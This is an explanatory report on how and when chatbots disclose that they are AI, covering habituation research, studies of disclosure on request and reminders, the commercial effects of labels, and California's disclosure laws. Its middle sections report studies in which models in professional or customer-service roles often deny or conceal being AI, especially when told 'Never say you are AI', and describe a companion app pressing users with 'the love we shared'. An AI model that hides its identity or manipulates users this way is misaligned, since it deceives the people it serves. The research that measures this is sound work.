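A conversation with a chatbot can stop and resume over months, so users may have to remember a single disclosure for much longer than they would one in an article or a video. Someone may read a notice on Monday and return to the same chat on Thursday to find a different party replying. A company can disclose before the chat opens, in the first message, in a badge that stays on the screen, at set intervals, when the subject turns sensitive, or when the user asks.

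American states differ on when chatbots must disclose that they are AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* reports that by October 2025 New York required companion chatbots to disclose this at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours. Utah required disclosure before people used the chatbot's features or when they asked, and Maine set no frequency.

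### Before the chat and in the first message

When a notice is on a screen that users must pass before they can type, everyone who enters that way sees it before saying anything private, and there are no replies to distract them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment used a card like this, and nearly everyone remembered the notice. But the experiment also used a banner, so we can't tell how well the card would have worked alone.

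People who arrive by another route never see the card. A customer may write to a shop through a general messaging app, or a child may pick up a tablet with a chat already open. If the company shows the card only once per account, people who return later must rely on memory. Most will remember that a companion app is a machine, but someone who used a clinic's chat window once, months ago, may not remember whether a person or a machine answered.

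A disclosure in the chatbot's first message appears where the user is already reading. It works in any text channel, including messaging apps where the company controls only the words it sends. But it scrolls out of sight after a few exchanges, and many apps reopen a saved chat at the latest message. The nearest equivalent on a phone call is a disclosure in the greeting, which callers cannot scroll back to.

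Neither kind of opening notice helps a customer whose chat passes from an employee to a bot, perhaps because the staff have gone home for the night. "You're chatting with Maria" is no longer true, so the company has to send a new notice when the change happens. It should also send one when an employee takes over from a bot, since the customer may otherwise go on treating the employee as a bot.

### A badge that stays on the screen

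A permanent badge reaches people who missed the opening notice or came back days later, if they see it. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reproduce two examples from January 2026. Character.AI, a platform for companion and role-play chatbots, displayed "This is A.I.", and Anthropic's Claude had a similar line. Both were in small type. The researchers suggest that the companies may have wanted to meet disclosure requirements without disturbing users who enjoy the illusion.

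Small permanent text is easy to miss in a chat, just as it is on a page. In MediaScience's test of video advertisements, even text that stayed on the screen throughout informed only about a fifth of the viewers who needed it. More people may notice a badge beside the input field than one in a header, because they look at the field to type, but this is a guess based on where people look in other formats.

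Callers have no screen to look at, so they can't see a badge. A badge is also part of the app, not the model behind it, so other companies can build apps on the same model without a badge, as scammers will.

### How people stop seeing a repeated notice

Habituation is the decline in attention to a notice as people see it repeatedly. Much of the direct evidence comes from computer security warnings. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. The drop does not prove that people missed the warning, because the brain generally responds less to familiar pictures, including those that people recognise correctly.

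Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tracked the decline in attention to repeated warnings over five days. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They saw security warnings mixed with ordinary software screens, all shown for three seconds at a time, and each warning appeared four times a day. They rested their gaze on a warning 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth.

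The number of fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repetition within a day, or about 0.75 over the three repetitions. It rose by 0.37 overnight, recovering roughly half of the drop. The rest of the drop accumulated over the week.

Half the warnings changed each time, by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by jiggling or growing as they appeared. Attention to these fell about a third more slowly than attention to the warnings that stayed the same. The experiment had only 15 participants, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a second experiment found a similar pattern in ordinary phone use.

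In that experiment, 102 students spent three weeks installing and reviewing apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app would have. The researchers had told the students to reject any app with one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging their credit card or recording from the microphone at any time. Students who reviewed too many dangerous apps risked losing their course credit.

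At the start, students rejected 87 percent of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55 percent, while those who saw a changing design rejected 76 percent. Changing the design prevented about two thirds of the decline. Some students may have become careless because nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, but that would have affected both groups. Students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, so even a few warnings a day were enough to reduce their attention.

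These warnings differ from AI notices because the contents of each list changed, so the students had to read it. A chatbot's "AI" badge repeats one fact, so a user who ignores it on the fiftieth visit has usually lost nothing.

Customers who have become habituated to a badge may not notice when it changes from "Staff" to "AI." Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. The rapid repetition probably makes this figure too low for a chat window, but the result is still a good reason to announce a handover in the conversation as well as in the badge, because customers have to pass the announcement to reach the next reply.

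A company could keep its badge constant and use a different colour or a brief animation only when the user starts talking to a different party, because the badge then shows new information. Campus Technology's *Research* (2018) reports Vance's advice to show as few warnings as possible and to vary them enough that "people pay attention without being annoyed". Varying the badge at other times would give up the consistency that makes platform labels easy to find.

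### When the user asks

A chatbot can also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks whether it is human. Gausen and colleagues argue that developers should build this behaviour into the model, so that it works in any app and on the phone. Disclosure on request would also leave role-players undisturbed until they wanted to check. Under the proposal, a model could answer "Are you my girlfriend?" in character, because that is a question about a role, but would have to answer "Are you a human?" truthfully.

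People do have doubts that such an answer could settle. *RealityTest* (2026), a later benchmark from the same institute, reports a survey of 503 British adults, 62.6 percent of whom had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of the experiences they described involved customer service, which weakens the claim that everyone already assumes a company's chat window is run by a bot.

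The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries the last line of an imaginary conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31 percent of the 3,152 replies asked directly. Another 18 percent asked about the other party's life, such as "Are you married?", and 11 percent asked for a demonstration, such as a video call. A few tried to trick an AI into revealing itself. The remaining 37 percent made no clear attempt to find out. Some people had misunderstood the task, and others carried on with the conversation or ended it.

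Indirect questions can mislead users further. If a model is allowed to stay in character when asked personal questions, it can reply that it has been married for ten years, and the user will be more confident that they are talking to a person.

Direct questions often failed to get a disclosure too. The researchers gave 17 text models and six speech models roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. When asked directly, the text models disclosed between 8 and 92 percent of the time, depending on the model, and the speech models between 10 and 57 percent. Users can't know which phrasing of the question will work, and phrasing explained more of the variation than the choice of model did (26 versus 18 percent in text, and 37 versus 10 percent in speech).

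Combining the two sets of results gives a rough estimate. If 31 of every 100 users ask directly, the text model that disclosed most often would tell about 28 of them that it is an AI, and the one that disclosed least often would tell two or three. More users would find out if indirect questions sometimes led to disclosure, or if people asked again. But these participants were instructed to find out, and most people in real conversations suspect nothing, so the share who learn the truth in practice could easily be lower.

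Asking whether a chatbot is an AI works worst where deception does the most harm. In scenarios involving scams and other deception, participants asked directly less often than in customer service, and the models disclosed less often. On dating sites, participants may have worried about offending a real match. When the researchers gave the best-performing models the instruction "Never say you are AI", disclosure fell to between 3 and 27 percent. Newer models may resist such instructions better.

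*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found that models that acknowledged being AI more than 99 percent of the time under neutral instructions did so only 36 percent of the time when they played professionals. In a further test, adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 23 to 67 percent, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26 percent. A company that wants its chatbot to disclose that it is AI should therefore give it a specific instruction to do so, then test it in the role it will play.

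The same approach gives little protection against a company that wants to deceive. When Gausen and colleagues told models both to disclose whenever a user asked and to hide that they were AI, disclosure stayed below 25 percent. They considered a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always make a model disclose, but rejected it because inexperienced users would not know it and deceivers could block that exact phrase.

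The length of a conversation can also affect whether a model discloses that it is an AI when asked. *RealityTest* compared questions at the start of a conversation with the same kind of question after five, ten and 20 turns. Disclosure rose in some conversations and fell in others, and the choice of model did not reliably predict which. A company that tests only the first exchange could miss failures that occur when users ask later.

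### Reminders every few hours

A periodic reminder can appear even if the user suspects nothing, but when it appears depends on how the developer counts time. Suppose a chatbot gives a reminder after every three hours of continuous use. Someone who has six separate 25-minute conversations in a day gets no reminder in 150 minutes of use, while someone who talks for four hours without a break gets one after the third hour.

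| When the notice appears | Six 25-minute sessions | One four-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| Every three hours of continuous use | 0 | 1 |
| At the start of each session | 6 | 1 |
| At the start and every three hours | 6 | 2 |
| At the start of the day's first session | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the day's sessions would still give the first user no reminder, because 150 minutes is less than three hours. If the count carried over to the next day, the first reminder would come five minutes into that day's second session. A developer could also count all the time since the first message, including breaks between sessions. If the six sessions were spread from nine in the morning to nine at night, the user would then get up to four reminders. Two companies could therefore both advertise a three-hour reminder while one showed this user none that day and the other showed as many as four.

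A reminder after three hours usually comes too late for someone who does not know they are talking to a machine. Most customer service chats and most phone calls end well before then. In a more personal conversation, the user may by then have said things they would not have told a machine. A notice at the start of each session also reaches users on short visits, and it appears before they say anything new.

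The drawback is repetition, since six notices a day is slightly more than the number of warnings in the app-store experiment, where attention wore off within three weeks. A company could reduce the number by showing the notice only when someone returns after about a day away. Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovers overnight, so people should be more likely to read such a notice than one that appears an hour after the last. People who have been away longest are also the most likely to have forgotten that they were talking to an AI.

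### Reminding people who already know

Lawmakers also hope that reminders will stop people from becoming too attached to companion chatbots. In February 2026, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius (University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee) and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo (Michigan State University) argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may not work and could even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, explains their reasoning.

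Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companion is not human and become attached anyway. *Beyond humanism*, an article on companion chatbots, describes how users can know they are talking to a computer and still feel they are talking to "someone". If the attachment does not come from a mistaken belief that the chatbot is human, telling users that it is not human is unlikely to end it.

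Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that a reminder could strengthen the attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder that the listener is a machine might therefore lead them to confide more. WUWM, Milwaukee's public radio station, points out in its report on their article that what people tell a chatbot lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

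They also worry that reminders could distress users. Some users take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it is not a person, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Reminding an isolated person that their only source of support is artificial could make them feel more alone, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that it could increase the danger for someone already at risk of suicide.

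One reply is that some users do not know. In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, says some people don't realise chatbots "are not real because they're so convincing". Shen and her colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. They suggested that reminders within the chat could help, but did not test this.

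*RealityTest* also describes users who know at first that a companion is an AI but become less sure over time. Only seven of the 356 reports of uncertainty it collected concerned companion or therapy chatbots. The researchers had searched Reddit for discussions of uncertainty, so the reports cannot show how common this loss of certainty is, but a reminder would be useful to the users who experience it.

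The argument that reminders fail because users already know they are talking to a machine is also incomplete. Users can become attached despite knowing this, but that does not establish what happens when a chatbot reminds them mid-conversation. If a reminder can sadden people or lead them to confide more, it could also lead some of them to log off. Studies of people in relationships with chatbots also leave out anyone who lost interest because the chatbot was a machine.

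The predicted harms are uncertain for the same reason. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo said there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments, and called for research on their wording and timing. She and Laestadius accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, but object to assuming that required reminders will protect people who chose a chatbot for company.

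Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate two aims, informing people that they are talking to an AI and making them less attached to it. A notice meant to inform has succeeded when people can correctly say who is replying, so a reminder gives no new information to someone who already knows, though it may affect their feelings. A notice meant to reduce attachment has to make people depend on the chatbot less, and they can know it is an AI and still depend on it just as much.

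The wording of some reminders reflects the second aim. New York's reminder has to say that the companion is not human and cannot feel human emotion. An article in Tech Policy Press praises a North Carolina bill that would go further by making companies explain that their companions are statistical models that do not experience love or have preferences of their own. A user who knows that a companion is an AI may still believe that it loves them. Such users could learn something from this message that they would not learn from "I am an AI", though they may not accept it from the companion.

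Attachment is also only one reason people use chatbots too much. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), the study behind the UBC report, identifies two others, escape into role-play and endless question-and-answer sessions. People who cannot stop asking a chatbot for facts don't mistake it for a person, so a reminder that it is an AI would not correct any misunderstanding.

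For people who had become emotionally attached to an AI, building real-world relationships helped most. Some companies instead encouraged attachment. When users tried to delete their accounts, Character.AI told them they would lose "the love we shared". Removing that message might do more to reduce attachment than adding a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to an AI.

Suggesting a break might also help more than reminding people that they are talking to an AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This fits the idea that time spent with a chatbot matters more than knowing it is an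 AI, and California's three-hour notice to minors does suggest a break. But people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

The two aims also lead to opposite advice about sensitive subjects. The article in Tech Policy Press suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do the most harm in some of those conversations, and want researchers to find out when chatbots should pause them.

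Each side may be right about a different user. A patient about to describe symptoms to what they think is a nurse needs to know beforehand that it is a machine. A lonely person who has talked to the same named companion for a year probably doesn't need to be told, and hearing it at a low moment may hurt them. A clinic can show the notice just before its chatbot asks for symptoms, without analysing anything the patient has written, but a companion app would have to monitor private messages to detect an emotional moment. This raises the privacy problem that the Future of Privacy Forum describes for systems that look for signs of suicidal thoughts.

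According to the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), American states considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and signed 16 into law, without waiting for better evidence. Researchers could test the reminders directly in a trial as long as the one by Fang and colleagues, by randomly assigning new users of a companion app to an opening notice, periodic reminders, suggestions to take a break or none of these. They would need to ask participants who they thought was replying and how much they had come to depend on the app, and to watch for distress during the trial.

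## What follows recognition, and why disclosures are often weak or missing

Companies, campaigns and publishers design many of their own AI labels, and they usually care how people react. If people buy less or trust less once they recognise a machine, a more effective label harms its owner more, which gives the owner a reason to make it easy to miss.

### Recognising an advertisement and resisting it

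Researchers have studied these reactions longest in advertising. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) combined the results of 61 papers and expressed each effect as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is zero when disclosure makes no difference.

| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 |
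| Understanding the intent to persuade | 0.26 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.11 |
| Credibility of the message or its source | −0.13 |
| Opinion of the brand | −0.11 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise act | −0.02 |

When half the participants see a disclosure, a correlation of 0.26 means the two groups' average answers differ by about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. A correlation of −0.11 means a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Disclosures did more to inform people than to turn them against the brand. The effect on what people intended to do was tiny and could be due to chance, even though the estimate drew on more than 137,000 participants.

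Eisend and colleagues also estimated which kind of knowledge lowers people's opinion of a brand. People who recognised the content as advertising remembered the brand better, but recognition alone had no clear effect on their opinion of it. Opinions were lower among people who understood that someone was trying to persuade them. Some links in this analysis rest on only three or four results, and correlations cannot establish cause.

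Likewise, in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's randomised chatbot experiment, only the notice that revealed the chatbot's purpose and instructions reduced persuasion. That notice also led people to judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and to support stronger penalties against it. A campaign that could choose what to disclose would have good reason to say it uses AI without revealing the chatbot's purpose.

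However, vague wording does not necessarily protect an advertiser. In the meta-analysis, disclosures containing the word "advertising" correlated about twice as strongly with recognition as other disclosures did (0.42 against 0.20). They also did not lower credibility, whereas the others did. Only six results support the credibility finding, but it suggests that an unclear label can make people suspicious without informing them. The damage to brands shrank over the years the papers covered, while the effect on recognition stayed about the same.

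### A sales call that opens with a disclosure

Customers reacted much more strongly in a field experiment with a voice bot. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a call from a bot or an employee offering to renew a loan they had nearly repaid. When the bot did not disclose its identity, it sold as well as the company's proficient employees and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent.

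For every 100 sales by the undisclosed bot, the same number of calls would have produced about 20 sales with an opening disclosure and about 25 if made by inexperienced employees. Leeuwis reports in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?* that more than 56 percent of customers hung up after the disclosure. If those customers would otherwise have bought as often as the rest, the hang-ups alone would have cut sales from 100 to about 44. The further fall to 20 would then mean that the customers who stayed on the line bought less than half as often as they would have without the disclosure.

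The experiment also varied when the bot disclosed its identity. According to Leeuwis, disclosure after the customer had decided to renew hardly reduced sales, while disclosure at the end of the call reduced them more. Leeuwis advises marketers to reveal the bot's identity once the customer has decided, rather than at the start of the call. This protects the sale by withholding the information until the customer can no longer use it to decide.

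The meta-analysis found the opposite for opinions of the brand, which suffered most when the disclosure came after the sponsored content. Both results could hold if customers resent a late disclosure but do not cancel what they have just bought. A company that sells each customer a single loan may gain from disclosing late, while one that depends on repeat business could lose some of it later.

The penalty was probably so large because the disclosure told people something new. Leeuwis reports that 97 percent of customers did not recognise the undisclosed bot as a machine, whereas nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew. As a rough illustration of how a weak label benefits a seller, suppose that learning about the bot makes a customer 80 percent less likely to buy. A company whose disclosure reaches nine in ten customers would lose 72 percent of its sales, while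 one whose disclosure reaches one in ten would lose 8 percent, and both could say that they had disclosed.

Later evidence suggests that the loss depends heavily on the task. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from a Chinese freight platform's bot. Disclosure at the start made drivers about 11 percent less likely to respond. Drivers may care less who is calling when the call offers them work, and responding is also a smaller commitment than taking out a loan. Interjections and filler words made drivers more likely to respond. A company could use them to recover some of the responses it loses by disclosing, but they might also lead drivers who missed the disclosure to think a person was calling.

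### Clicks, posts and newsletters

AI labels on advertisements can also reduce clicks. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that click-through rates, the share of viewers who click on an advertisement, fell by 2.23 percentage points. The figure comes from *Is that your best effort?* by Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice (*Journal of Business Research*, June 2026), which covers eight studies, including experiments and data from Meta. A fall of that size would remove most of the clicks if the rate without a label were 3 percent, but only about a tenth of them if it were 20 percent.

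Patil and Rice found that people took the label as a sign of low effort and then assumed the product was poor. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) also found lower engagement with disclosed AI content, using data from TikTok and six experiments. They attributed most of the drop to a weaker parasocial connection (the one-sided bond viewers feel with a creator), because viewers thought the creator had made less effort. Signs of greater effort reduced the drop.

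These reactions give advertisers a reason to choose words that emphasise the human contribution. In a small interview study that MediaCat also describes, people aged 18 to 30 trusted advertisements "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones, which they called "cheap" and "lazy".

Other studies found no penalty, or even a benefit. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that disclosing ChatGPT's involvement had a positive effect, based on a field experiment on social media and a survey experiment. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure could raise engagement while lowering people's opinion of the quality. People may click out of curiosity or comment to complain, so engagement is a poor measure of approval. MediaScience's test of video advertisements found no significant harm,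 but its labels informed few viewers.

The same problem affects the news experiment by Adena and colleagues, who offered readers the outlet's weekly newsletter after the article. In every group, between 36.5 and 39.3 percent of readers wanted it, whether they saw the photograph or the AI image, and whether or not a line identified the image's source. But readers who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter than those who believed it was real, even among readers who had seen the real photograph.

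If belief caused that difference, an effective label would substantially reduce the outlet's sign-ups. This label raised the share of readers who thought the image was AI by only about six points, so a 10-point drop among those additional readers would lower the overall sign-up rate by about 0.6 points. The experiment could not reliably detect an average change below 5.5 points. Its null result shows that this label was harmless to the outlet, but is little evidence about a label that most readers would notice.

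The difference may also arise because readers who already disliked the outlet were quicker to guess that it used AI. The researchers asked about the image only after readers had decided on the newsletter. Adena and colleagues used the random assignment of labels to try to separate the two explanations. Their analysis suggested that believing an image is AI does lower people's opinion of the outlet, but the estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to show whether it also reduces those. The analysis is valid only if the label affects readers solely by changing this belief, and some might think better of an outlet for being open.

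### Knowing and being persuaded anyway

An experiment on political messages comes closer to showing what happens when a label does inform people. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author.

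Of the participants given the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, as did 89.3 percent of those given the false human label. Without a label, 31 percent thought that AI had written the message, 39 percent thought a person had, and the others were unsure. The AI label therefore informed about 92 percent of the people who would not otherwise have thought that AI wrote the message ((94.6 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31)), far more than any label on a web page or video has. It had an advantage over those labels because it introduced the message in a survey, where people had little else to look at.

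On average, the messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Participants who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a margin of error from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The label informed only about 64% of participants, so a loss of 1.73 points across the whole group would mean a loss of about 2.7 points among those it informed. Learning that AI wrote the message could therefore have removed about a quarter of its effect, but probably not much more. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

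The word "expert" may have helped the AI label, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages. A plain "AI-generated" label on a less carefully checked text might reduce the text's influence. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on health information, cites work by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. Older participants in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

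Labels can leave purchases largely unchanged too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book with the help of a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. People picked a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time with the search engine and 61.2 percent of the time with a chatbot that promoted those books. When the researchers warned chatbot users about the promotion and put "Sponsored" beside the books, the figure was 55.5 percent, and the drop from 61.2 percent could be due to chance.

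In another version, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. People then noticed the promotion less, but chose a sponsored book only 40.7 percent of the time, probably because the chatbot had to be more subtle. An open sales pitch with labels sold more than a hidden one without them, so concealment may not always increase sales. However, the labels disclosed sponsorship, not AI identity, and everyone knew they were using a chatbot.

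### When the origin is the evidence

AI labels do seem to affect belief when the content is an image of an event. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, such as one of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. The researchers compared labels about process with labels about harm, the two kinds that Helberger and colleagues distinguish.

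Every label made people less likely to believe the post. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that combined an AI disclosure with a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. But in both experiments, "AI-generated" alone had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. Participants thought it explained the image's origin better than the warnings did.

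The contrast with Gallegos and colleagues makes sense, because the quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. A photograph persuades people by seeming to record a real event, and it loses that force if a machine invented the scene. A platform that only wants to explain an image's origin can use a process label, but one that wants to stop a fake image of an arrest from spreading probably also needs to say that the arrest did not happen.

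These effects are small, perhaps partly because the label was a modest banner below the image, which some participants said they missed at first. All the images were misleading, so any loss of belief made people more accurate. The same scepticism towards an accurate illustration or a true headline would make them less accurate. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, caution that their results come only from the United States and Britain. They cite a survey in which Americans felt negatively about others sharing AI-generated content, while people in Mexico and Brazil felt positively.

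### Why recognition is worth having

An AI label may still be useful even if it leaves a message as persuasive as before. An earlier version of the paper by Gallegos and colleagues concludes only that reducing persuasion should not be the main reason for requiring labels. People also use a speaker's identity to decide whether to continue a conversation, what to reveal and whom to hold responsible for a mistake. They may reasonably treat the claim "this cream cured my rash" differently once they know it came from an AI, which cannot have had a rash.

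Recognition also matters when people judge public support by how many others seem to share a view. A hundred posts in favour of a new road look like the views of a hundred residents. A reader who learns that one program wrote them all no longer has that evidence of support, even if each argument is still as convincing. An experiment that shows each person a single message cannot measure this effect.

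An experiment that requires people to stay in a conversation can't show whether they would leave after learning that they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. Customers in the experiment by Luo and colleagues could hang up, and most did. The company lost sales because customers acted on the disclosure, which suggests that it mattered to them.

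Some of those customers may have judged the bot unfairly. They thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic when they knew it was a bot, although it sold as well as proficient employees when customers did not know. In INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), Luo argues that bots could also benefit customers, because companies save on labour and can charge less. But a bot that is good at selling loans may not be good at advising people whether to take one, and the sales figures do not show how many customers were better off with a renewal. If customers are prejudiced against a competent bot, the company can give them evidence that it is competent while still disclosing that it is a bot.

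### What people infer from a missing label

Labels can also change how people judge posts without them. Suppose that AI made 40 of every 100 posts in a feed and the platform labels half of those. Then 20 of the 80 unlabelled posts, or 25 percent, are AI-made. A reader who knew the original share would be right to lower their estimate for an unlabelled post from 40 to 25 percent. But a reader who assumes that the platform labels every AI-made post would lower it to zero and be wrong about one unlabelled post in four.

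Wittenberg and colleagues call this risk "implied authenticity". Warnings on false headlines have had this effect, but it is less certain whether AI labels do. Wittenberg and colleagues could not test it because they showed each person only one post, and they cite Altay and Gilardi's work as a reason for doubt.

The mistake should be more common among people who notice labels and trust the platform to apply them, since someone who has never seen a label won't draw conclusions from a missing one. Making labels more prominent is safest when the platform also labels most AI content. If it labelled 36 of the 40 AI-made posts in the example, only 4 of the 64 unlabelled posts, about 6 percent, would be AI-made.

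Readers who correctly infer that a person made something still don't know whether it is true. A genuine photograph of a flood in another country needs no AI label, but it is misleading under a headline about last night's storm. Readers who treat AI labels as a check on accuracy will miss this kind of deception.

Publishers could instead mark genuine content, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Adena and colleagues found that adding the news agency's credit to the real photograph only reduced the share of readers who thought it was AI-generated from 47.2 to 42.9 percent.

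### Why labels are weak or missing

The incentive to use a weak label is clearest in political advertising, where a campaign that wants to keep viewers' trust would choose the smallest type the law allows. In the study by the political consultants' foundation, viewers' approval of a mock mayoral advertisement fell sharply when the AI disclaimer appeared. Campaigns & Elections reports that larger type measurably reduced trust, while many viewers did not notice the disclaimer in smaller type.

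Sometimes the rules allow companies to omit the label. In its voluntary framework, the advertising trade body IAB (2026) asks for a consumer label only when AI shapes the content in a way that could mislead a reasonable person. This spares viewers a notice about every retouched background, but advertisers judge whether their own work is misleading, and the IAB cannot enforce the framework. An advertisement made mostly by AI may therefore meet the industry's standard without a label.

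Competition also discourages disclosure. If one lender's bot discloses itself at the start of a call and a rival's does not, the lender that discloses bears the loss and the rival may gain the customer. A law that binds both removes that disadvantage only if the authorities can find the companies that break it. On social media, platforms rely partly on creators to declare their use of AI, and the findings of Carney and colleagues suggest that creators who declare it will get less engagement.

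Missing labels are also harder to count than weak ones, because an auditor first has to know that AI made the content. Appearance is not reliable evidence, since the readers mistook a press photograph for an AI image. An auditor can start with fakes that journalists have exposed, as Wittenberg and colleagues did to find images for their experiments. But journalists have less reason to investigate a picture that already has a label, so an audit of these fakes would probably overstate how often labels are missing.

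An auditor can test a platform's detection by uploading AI-made pictures and counting how many the platform labels by itself. This does not measure how often ordinary creators disclose that their posts are AI-made. For political advertisements, the auditor also has to check which state's law applied and whether it covered that use of AI. The most reliable evidence would be the production records of a random sample of advertisements, but campaigns are unlikely to hand these over unless a regulator can demand them.

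## What California's laws require, tested against the evidence

California has separate disclosure laws for deceptive bots, companion chatbots, customer service chatbots, health messages and AI-made media. Most require a clear notice but let companies decide where and when it appears. Bills labeled SB began in the state Senate, and those labeled AB began in the Assembly.

| Law | Who it covers | Where or when the notice must appear | Who can enforce it |
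|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1001 (2018) | People who use online bots deceptively to sell or to sway votes | Not specified | Nobody named |
| AB 3030 (2024) | Health providers that send AI-written clinical messages | Depends on the medium | Licensing bodies |
| SB 942 (2024) | Makers of widely used image, video and audio generators | On the content, if the tool's user wants it | State and local government lawyers |
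| SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | Not specified for adults | Injured users |
| SB 1119 (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots with child users | "Periodically" in long conversations | Prosecutors and harmed children |
| AB 1609 (2026) | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | In the medium of the conversation | Prosecutors |

### Where "clear and conspicuous" comes from

The phrase "clear and conspicuous" comes from American advertising law. In 1970 the Federal Trade Commission told television advertisers to give disclosures in sound and picture at the same time, in large letters that contrasted with the background, with no music over the spoken words. Its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, cover influencers and other paid endorsers. The Guides define a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that is "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand.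 If a claim is spoken, its disclosure should be spoken too, and online disclosures should be "unavoidable".

A court that applied this definition to AI notices would reject many of the weak designs in the experiments, such as pale grey type or a notice hidden behind the word "more". But the Guides concern endorsements, and neither SB 243 nor AB 1609 refers to them or defines the phrase. A California court could also look to the looser definition in the state's law on automatically renewing subscriptions, under which type can be clear and conspicuous if it is larger than the surrounding text or in a contrasting colour, so that it calls attention to the words. The red box that Amazeen and Wojdynski tested would probably meet that definition, but it informed only about 8 percent of the readers who needed it.

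### The 2018 bot law and the attempt to replace it

A person violates SB 1001 only by using an online bot with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message and to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law is therefore narrower than its reputation as a ban on undisclosed bots. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), a bill to amend the law, includes the original wording.

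A company that hides its bot's identity but describes its product honestly can therefore argue that it has done nothing unlawful. SB 1001 probably would not have covered the voice bot in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, because the loans it offered were real and it called people by phone, not online.

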